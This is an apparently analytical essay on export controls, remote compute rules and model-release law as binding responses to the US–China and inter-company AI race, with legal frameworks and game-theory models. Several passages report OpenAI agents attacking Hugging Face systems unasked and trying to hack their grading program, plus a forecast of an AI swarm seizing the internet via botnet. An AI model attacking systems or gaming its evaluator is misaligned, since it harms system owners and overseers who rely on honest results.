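# Export controls, compute access and model-release rules as binding responses to the AI race

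## The AI race and the three points where law can act

Governments that want to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence by law can act at three main points: the sale of the chips that AI needs, the use of the computing power those chips supply, and the release of the finished models. These laws are aimed mostly at frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. A small number of US and Chinese companies build them, and people in industry and government commonly call the competition a race. Race dynamics are the pressure on developers or states to move faster and take more risk because they fear that a rival will get ahead. Many of the participants have publicly promised restraint, but a promise does not bind them as a law does, because a law places a duty on a named class of persons and sets a consequence for breach.

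### A race between companies and a race between states

In November 2026, a training delay at Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, illustrated the pressure between companies. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called six weeks a substantial sacrifice in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and it had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical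 blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes that warning and points out that Anthropic is the only source for the original and new start dates, so no outsider can check that the delay happened.

Under the same pressure, the United States and China are competing over computing power. US rules barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American AI chips, but those companies could apparently still rent time on the chips in data centers elsewhere, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In mid-November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, issued a rule against the practice. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington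 think tank, estimates that rented foreign capacity supplies about 24% of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

China has effectively blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip that Washington approved for sale, to push its companies towards domestic alternatives, as Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports. The same article says Chinese developers are only around six months behind their American counterparts. The BIS rule took effect on November 19, the day Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

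Each contest makes the other harder to slow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A company that wants to slow down has to worry about domestic competitors, and a government that could slow all of them at once has to worry about China. The room to slow down depends on the size of the US lead. In a passage of the essay that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, a somewhat larger lead than the six months given above.

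### Why binding rules are a live question at the end of 2026

Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he saw a further acceleration since roughly the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Its full form, in which a system builds a better successor without human participation, had not arrived by the end of November, but Amodei wrote in the second essay, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that AI "may be capable of it in the near future".

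The September essay also describes an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, and fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast is one executive's judgment about systems that did not yet exist, and his company has its own legislation to promote.

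The US government has responded to the AI race mainly with voluntary commitments. At the end of September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House commitment on audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball treats this as a continuation of self-regulation. As of October, Congress had passed no federal AI law, and Trump had dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, and Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions ahead of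 the change of power in Congress.

### From chip to released model

A frontier model starts with hardware. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD design the processors. Fabricators such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China manufacture them, and other firms assemble and test the finished parts. The chips then go into servers, and data centers often hold thousands of these servers.

A data-center operator can use its computing capacity itself or rent it out. Remote access means using the chips in someone else's data center, usually by renting capacity. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. Remote access therefore fits poorly within export law, which developed around things that cross borders.

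Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, use the chips for training. In training, a computer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. A model has billions of weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A thief who copied the weights would have the result of the training run without paying for it, which is why Anthropic wanted to protect them before it trained again. Answering each user request also takes computing power, so a developer short of chips has trouble serving its customers as well as training new models.

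Release, the last step, means making the model available outside its developer. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, so that it can still change the model, refuse a user or switch the service off. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download and run, after which no order can recall the copies. Using a hosted model differs from remote access to chips, because a customer who rents chips decides what to run on them and can train its own model, while a customer of a hosted model can only send it requests.

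### Sale, use and release

Several public authorities can act along this chain. Congress passes federal statutes, including the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its authority. US states have written their own laws for frontier developers, while Congress has not. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. China's Commerce Ministry administers Chinese export controls and takes part in trade talks with Washington.

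**Sale of chips.** Here the law binds chipmakers and anyone else who exports or resells their products, usually through a license requirement, which bans a transaction unless the authority permits it in advance. In January, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that the agency would consider sales of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) include a cap on shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what goes to customers for use in the United States. The recipient must also screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from gaining remote access. A licensed exporter who shipped more than the cap allows would be in breach, as would a reseller in a third country who sent servers on to China without a license. *BIS confirms advanced chip license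 requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that BIS guidance of May 2026 extends the license requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so buying through one does not avoid it.

Evasion of export controls seems widespread. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) claims that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the power they draw, ended up in China. Hindustan Times reports that the Institute for Progress attributes a fifth of China's AI computing power to smuggling. Both figures are outside estimates, since the participants hide the trade.

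**Use of compute.** Here the law can bind the operator of a data center as well as the firm that supplied it. BIS measures a chip's computing power in total processing performance (TPP). Under the November rule, a license is required when a data center anywhere in the world gives more than 12,000,000 TPP to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

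Suppose a Malaysian operator was already renting 1,000 of these chips to a Chinese developer when the rule took effect. The operator has until February 2027 to obtain a US license or drop the customer. If it does neither, it risks fines, criminal charges or a place on a US trade blacklist, Mint reports. The rule exempts some commercial uses, such as online shops' recommendation systems, but otherwise the license requirement depends on who the customer is and how much capacity it gets. The rule would not apply to an American developer renting a hundred times as much capacity for a more dangerous project.

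At the **release of the model**, the law binds the frontier developer. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to *United States*, an overview by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028.

Export law can also act on model release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models. A single foreign user could have put the company in breach. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality and, according to Rozenshtein, withdrew both models from everyone within hours. The legal basis for such an order is open to dispute. Mayer Brown (2026) objects that BIS had consistently not treated remote use of software as an export.

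Release rules that apply only when a model reaches the public don't cover how its developer uses it before then. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months, for instance to help build the next one. Amodei wants risk assessments to begin when a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary of his proposals.

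### Whom a measure restrains

Two measures can act at the same point in the chain but limit different parties. Rival-restraint limits a competitor, self-restraint limits the actor that adopts the measure, and mutual restraint limits both.

BIS's rule on remote access is a rival-restraint measure. It may even speed up the United States, because the chips that Chinese customers give up could go to American companies, which have trouble building enough data centers at home, as Mint notes. The rival can also adapt. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, cites analysts who expect demand for affordable AI services to accelerate China's shift to its own chips. A government can also bargain such a measure away. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes US policy as facing a choice between a transactional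 approach to China and robust enforcement.

Anthropic's six-week delay is voluntary and has no legal force. The company has also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Diario TI reports that Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every frontier company. The comparison is rough, since the statutory wait would apply only to models much more capable than their predecessors. Still, race dynamics would lead one to expect this gap, because a company will accept a longer wait if its competitors must wait too.

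The label also depends on the level of the race. That proposed law would be mutual restraint among American developers, but self-restraint by the United States in its race with China, because Chinese developers could carry on as before. A state may also limit its own companies for reasons that have little to do with safety. China's block on the H200, for example, deprives Chinese developers of useful chips today to make the country more competitive later.

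The United States and China have hardly begun to practice mutual restraint. Trump and Xi have agreed to improve communication on AI-related risks, which limits neither side's development. Amodei wants the US to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls, so that the controls protect the lead that gives the US room to restrain its own development. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei allows and asks him to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The question matters because fear of authoritarian states is only one of Amodei's reasons against a pause. He also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and an agreement with China would address neither.

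## What makes a measure binding

A measure is binding if it places a legal duty on a named class of persons and sets a consequence for breach, as BIS's license requirement for advanced chips does. Anthropic's six-week delay involved no such duty or consequence, since the company could have started training in the third week without breaking any law.

People often use three other words in place of "binding", but they mean different things. A text is *enforceable* when a lawmaker or agency has adopted it as law and its wording is precise enough for an authority or court to find a breach and impose the consequence. It is *enforced* when an authority does this. It is *effective* when people change their conduct as its drafters wanted.

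A measure can have some of these properties without the others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds its parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but the wording is so loose that a court would struggle to say when a state had broken it. A speed limit on a road without police is enforceable but not enforced. If prosecutors won many cases against chip smugglers but chips kept flowing to China, the export controls would be enforced but not very effective. If a company keeps a voluntary promise, the promise is effective even though it isn't binding.

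Whether a measure is binding does not depend on how much it demands. A law requiring developers to file a one-page form each year would be binding, while a voluntary halt to all training would not.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Most agreements between states mix law and politics. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes how legal an agreement is along three dimensions. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the parties, so that others can judge their behavior under the rules and procedures of law. Precision means that the rule unambiguously defines what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and sometimes make further rules.

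Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. A US statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to a third party. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West agreement on security and cooperation, is moderately precise and explicitly not binding. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, uses vague language to ban "conspiracies in restraint of trade", but courts have developed a detailed body of precedent on what the phrase means. Abbott and colleagues therefore consider such arrangements virtually equal to those with precise rules. When they rank combinations of the three dimensions, they give obligation the most weight, delegation less and precision the least.

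Even in a formal treaty, drafters have many ways to weaken a duty that looks firm. The UN climate convention requires states to act on greenhouse gases, but only after considering their own development priorities. The charter of the International Monetary Fund, also a treaty, requires members only to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies.

An increase in one dimension can also reduce another. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that precision indicates high legalization but may indicate low delegation, because a detailed rule leaves less for a court to decide. At the 1998 conference on the International Criminal Court, the United States asked for exact definitions of each crime in order to limit the court's authority.

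Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave compliance out of their definition. If a rule counted as law only when states obeyed it, nobody could investigate whether legal form makes states more likely to obey. They also reject the older view that law needs a sovereign who can coerce, because almost no international institution would pass that test. A definition of "binding" that requires a consequence for breach is only slightly narrower than theirs, because international law already entitles an injured state to reparation and lets it retaliate in proportion, for example by withdrawing trade concessions. The injured state usually has to impose these consequences alone.

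### The six questions

The three dimensions were designed for comparing international institutions, and they barely cover how anyone would detect a breach or whether the enforcing agency has enough investigators. How binding an AI measure is can depend heavily on both. Six questions cover the three dimensions and these practical points.

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| What legal force has the text? | Adopted under a power to make law, and in force | Adopted, but suspended or not yet in force | A speech, pledge or draft, or a text that disclaims legal force |
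| Who is bound? | A class that outsiders can identify, such as all developers above a set training compute | One addressee, or a class that depends on a secret or unfinished test | Nobody, or only volunteers for as long as they wish |
| What exactly must they do, above what threshold? | A stated act at a stated threshold | A general standard, such as "reasonable care", that a court or agency must fill in | An aim, or a duty to try |
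| How would a breach be detected? | Inspections, independent audits or records that an authority can check | Self-reports, tips and whistleblowers | Only the bound party's own word |
| Who can impose what penalty, and with what staff? | A named authority with a stated penalty and the staff to bring cases | A penalty on paper, with few staff or no independent enforcer | Nothing beyond bad publicity |
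| How easily can it be waived or withdrawn? | Only through new legislation or a public procedure with reasons | By a new rule of the same agency, or after a notice period | By one official or company, at once or in private |

In the last row, "yes" means that the measure is hard to undo. A text counts as enforceable only if none of the answers on legal force, who is bound, the duty and the penalty is "no". A suspended rule becomes enforceable only when the suspension ends. A "no" on detection or withdrawal leaves a text enforceable, but enforcement will probably be rare or short-lived. The answers do not add up to a score, because a text without legal force is unenforceable whatever the other five answers are.

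A precise duty can still be lax. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour less than usual. The vague instruction slows them down, while a speed limit of 55 would not. Similarly, a law could define frontier models by an exact training-compute threshold that no existing model reaches.

Detection is harder when the conduct takes place abroad. BIS's *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008), which revised the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), responds to an objection that nobody could enforce the agency's rules on transfers within a foreign country. It cites the agency's export control officers in Beijing, Hong Kong, Abu Dhabi, New Delhi and Moscow, who check how buyers use American goods. Those officers work with host governments and local businesses, so detection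 depends partly on people whom the United States does not control.

A shortage of staff or money can limit a penalty as much as its wording does. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July 2026 BIS was asking to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. The same month, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to the agency about its staffing, enforcement and a slowdown in its regulatory work.

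A license requirement has a built-in waiver, because the authority can always approve an application. According to BIS's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, the main US export blacklist, mostly for the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei. From the second to the fourth quarter of 2025, BIS granted 16 new ones. The periods differ in length and the agency is praising its own new leadership, but the difference in length is far too small to explain the gap. Officials can also loosen a license after agreeing on its terms. Other agencies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS had sometimes removed agreed license conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

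### From announcement to application

A measure usually passes through five stages, and a different document proves each one. A speech, press release or fact sheet shows that it has been announced, and a bill or proposed rule shows that it has been drafted. The signed statute, or the final rule in the official gazette (the Federal Register for US agencies), shows that it has been adopted. It is in force if the effective date in that text has passed and no later notice has suspended it. A license decision, order, fine or judgment against a named party shows that it has been applied.

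BIS followed the standard rulemaking procedure for its 2008 revision. It published a proposed rule, invited comments and received one. It answered the comment's four objections and adopted the text as proposed. The final rule took effect on the day of publication.

The rollout of the Affiliates Rule was much less orderly. The rule extends export restrictions to foreign companies in which one or more listed companies together own at least 50%. BIS issued it in September 2025 with one day's notice, according to Timura and Toussaint's *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (2026). On November 1 the White House announced a one-year suspension in a fact sheet. On November 12 BIS published the rule that carried out the suspension, effective November 10, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China suspended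 its own export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

On September 23, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries had extended the truce to January 10, 2027. Most observers expected the rule's suspension to continue as well, but the Federal Register still listed November 10 as the date it would return. National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) advised companies to prepare for that date, because the government had not explicitly confirmed that the extension covered the rule. BIS published the necessary notice on November 9, one day before the deadline. Until then, the announcement and the legal text had given different dates for almost seven weeks, and only the legal text could have protected an exporter.

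At the start of December 2026, the Affiliates Rule was still adopted law, but it was suspended and imposed no duties. Its requirements return when the suspension expires, unless BIS acts again. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* suggests that the date of their return may depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy.

### Six hard cases

An interim final rule creates full legal duties from its effective date, and the agency considers public comments afterwards. Most federal agencies need a special reason to skip the comment period, but BIS has a standing exemption. FindLaw's *50 U.S.C. § 4821* reproduces the provision of the Export Control Reform Act that exempts export-control functions, with narrow exceptions, from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and judicial review. The President must still notify two congressional committees of proposed amendments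 in advance. BIS used interim final rules for its chip controls of October 2022 and again a year later for *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

An interim final rule therefore does well on legal force and can do well on every other question except withdrawal. The exemption that lets BIS impose a duty overnight also lets it lift one just as fast, so exporters and supporters of a rule both have little protection against sudden changes. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that BIS relied on the exemption to prolong that suspension and did not consider the comments it had received on the Affiliates Rule.

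**An "is informed" letter** imposes a license requirement on one company without public rulemaking. BIS gets its authority to issue these letters from published regulations, including *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. Under an end-use control like this one, whether an item needs a license depends on what the buyer will do with it. The control normally applies only if the exporter knows of the forbidden use, but paragraph (b) also lets BIS inform a company that a particular sale needs a license because the risk of such use is unacceptable. Only a specified senior official can give or direct the notice, and if it is given orally, a written version must follow within two working days. Under the 2008 revision, which covers similar controls on weapons-related uses, a company that receives a notice while its goods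 are in transit must stop the shipment until it has a license.

An "is informed" letter immediately changes the recipient's legal position. In May 2025, BIS sent such letters to tell many companies that their existing licenses were no longer valid, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025). A "red flag" letter instead warns a company that a customer may have diverted goods and calls for more checks, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) explains.

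An is-informed letter binds its recipient as much as a regulation would, but it barely constrains the industry, because a competitor without a letter can often continue to sell. Some recipients consider this unfair, a trade lawyer said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The government does not publish the letters, although they often precede public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), which discusses the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the letters do not require the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that ordinary license decisions need, S&P Global reports. Because BIS can issue a letter privately and on its own, it can also easily withdraw one without the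 public knowing.

An executive order that sets up a voluntary scheme binds the officials who must build it, but not the companies invited to join. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, for example, gives agencies deadlines and rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that such a scheme could still become an informal standard that companies feel unable to ignore. Officials can add to the pressure if they hold binding powers under another law. Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's path. Any duty in that case would come from export law, and a company that declined to take part would not have breached the order.

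A company's safety policy can become legally binding if a statute requires the company to publish and follow it and lets a regulator fine departures. The World Bank's internal policies on environmental assessment similarly become legally binding when the bank writes them into loan agreements, and an inspection panel supervises compliance. But the bank writes conditions for its borrowers, while an AI developer under such a statute would write its own. The developer could make its policy so vague that it would be almost impossible to break, or, if free to amend the policy at will, could remove a duty shortly before breaching it. How precise the policy is and how easily the company can withdraw it therefore depend on whether the statute sets minimum content and restricts changes.

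**A government contract condition** binds through contract law. The agency that buys a model can require tests or security measures and can end the contract if the supplier doesn't comply. The condition binds only suppliers, and a developer can avoid it by giving up the government's business, so its force depends mainly on how much the developer wants the contract. Ropes & Gray cite California's certification scheme for AI vendors, which covers only companies that sell to the state, as a standard that could still shape the wider market.

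**A treaty without inspection** can be binding and precise even though nobody has the authority to verify compliance or rule on a breach. Abbott and colleagues place the US–Soviet arms control treaties in this group, with high obligation and precision but low delegation. Most such treaties also let a party leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. A treaty of this kind can work if each side can observe the other from outside. If the forbidden activity is easy to hide, the treaty remains legally binding but gives each side little reassurance that the other is complying. It also binds states rather than companies, so a developer would normally have no duty until its government passed a law implementing the treaty.

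### The case for soft law

Commitments that are weak in obligation, precision or delegation are usually called soft law. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) describe the advantages of hard law but emphasize that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements, which have significant advantages of their own.

The most obvious advantage of soft law is speed. The White House accord of September 2026, for example, needed no vote in Congress. Soft law can also bring more candor. A developer that fears a penalty will probably talk to its lawyers before it tells a regulator about a near miss, and the regulator may learn less as a result. But a voluntary channel doesn't remove this fear by itself. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that data companies share with a planned government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities could later be subpoenaed,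 though it adds that a 2015 statute may protect some of this sharing from liability. Candor under a voluntary scheme may therefore depend on hard law that protects companies that share information.

The ease of revising a voluntary scheme is a more contested advantage. Lawmakers who write a technical threshold into a statute have to guess how the technology will develop, while members of a voluntary scheme can change their tests within weeks. But a binding rule can also be written to allow for change. The founders of the European Economic Community banned price-fixing by name, because they could identify it in advance, and left other distortions of competition to a general standard for the European Court to apply. Uncertainty about AI therefore supports a broad duty with a competent interpreter as much as it supports a voluntary pledge. Without such an interpreter, companies will interpret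 the duty themselves, and it will lose much of its advantage over a pledge.

A binding rule may also not last if it is introduced too early. In May 2025, according to Just Security, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the Biden administration's "AI diffusion" export controls because they would have stifled innovation. Being a formal regulation did not protect the policy from a change of administration.

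Soft law is the better choice when nobody can yet describe the dangerous conduct well enough to prohibit it, or when each party is willing to follow a norm as long as the others do, as with many technical standards. It may also be better when the only hard rule with enough political support would fix a very low standard for years. It is a poor choice when a party can gain by breaking the norm and the others could not detect or punish the breach.

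Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, treat binding (hard) and non-binding (soft) law as alternatives, complements and antagonists. A voluntary scheme might supply the tests that a later statute makes compulsory, or it might give opponents a reason to call the statute unnecessary.

The protection of the ozone layer is an encouraging example of international commitments becoming stricter. In 1985, states adopted a convention in general language that mostly encouraged action. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, with precise, detailed rules, and they have since developed a procedure for dealing with noncompliance. Because the 1985 convention was already a binding treaty, the case offers only limited support for the hope that a purely voluntary pledge will become binding. Abbott and colleagues take no position on whether legalization generally increases over time.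 Whaling rules have stayed at about the same level of legalization even as their substance changed, and international monetary rules became less legalized when states moved from fixed to floating exchange rates.

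## The argument that a race needs binding rules

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes this exchange as the starting point for a mathematical model of the problem. After Amodei's essay in September, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The letter urges the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing frontier AI, but it does not oblige anyone to slow down.

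The case for going further and making restraint compulsory has five premises:

1. Racing raises the risk of a disaster.
2. A developer that slows down alone loses ground.
3. Promises do not remove the fear of losing ground, because a rival can break them.
4. A rule that covers every relevant developer, with detection and a penalty, does remove it.
5. Governments can make such a rule.

The conclusion needs all five, and each is open to dispute.

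### A two-player example

Suppose that two developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains one point by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B restrains, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats the claim that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma as a central tenet of the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and rejects that claim.

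Suppose a law bans racing. An authority catches a racer with probability p and imposes a penalty F, so the expected penalty for racing is pF. Since racing gains a developer one point, restraint becomes the better choice for both developers when pF exceeds 1. If the authority catches one racer in four, the penalty must exceed 4 points.

The law also has to cover both players. If it binds only A, B still gains a point by racing. A restrains and gets 0, less than it would get with no law, while B gets 4.

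If racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the racer would have to live with a higher chance of disaster, a developer that expects its rival to restrain itself prefers restraint, by 3 to 2. One that expects its rival to race still prefers to race, by 1 to 0. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, and a developer will restrain itself if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Assurance, such as inspections that let each side see what the other is doing, can then bring about restraint without punishment. A modest penalty also helps, since a pF of only 0.5 lowers the threshold for restraint from a one-in-two chance that the rival will restrain itself to one in four.

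In this second version, a law that binds only A is enough, because B does better by restraining itself once it knows that A will. People who disagree about binding rules often disagree, without saying so, about which version is closer to the real race.

### Why racing might raise the risk

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race leaves less time for alignment work, diverts resources from safety research, and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the dangers harder.

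*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this intuition. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds losing.

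Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to another team is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n teams, the expected loss from this is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, they keep full safety.

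With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%, and with five teams it rises to 80%. If the enmity e between the two teams falls to 0.5, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. Nobody can measure µ or e for real companies, so these numbers only illustrate how competition can create this risk even when every team wants to avoid a disaster.

Human behavior also provides some evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The experimenters found that unsafe choices came from early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind, as well as from participants'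 taste for risk. However, only the unsafe player bore the risk, as in an early model of AI races, *To regulate or not* (2019). A disaster that also hit the cautious player would change the incentives, so the experiment is better evidence for the claim about competitive pressure than for any claim about catastrophes.

The main objection is that these models assume what they set out to explain. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that existing models mostly cover winner-takes-all races. It argues that AI development need not follow that pattern if institutions favor cooperation, for example through shared safety benchmarks, joint testing or a "Windfall Clause" that would spread extraordinary AI profits more widely. But such arrangements weaken a race by making it less harmful to lose, as lower enmity does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and their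 promise does not show that an existing race is harmless.

### Can a developer slow down alone?

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The company pledged to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective February 24, dropped that pledge. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors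 are blazing ahead".

This is good evidence that a leading developer feared losing ground, but weak evidence that it would have lost any. Anthropic conceded that the situation had not yet arisen, and it had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

The old pledge was also less firm than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe a footnote that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also argue that if collective action is the real problem, as Anthropic says, the company should be campaigning harder for regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, had already addressed this point, saying that "sufficient regulation isn't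 looking likely".

Within six months, OpenAI did roughly what Anthropic had said a company could not commit to doing alone. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It held back its largest planned training run for longer; OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart to August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers.

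The company also delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, a model it later judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

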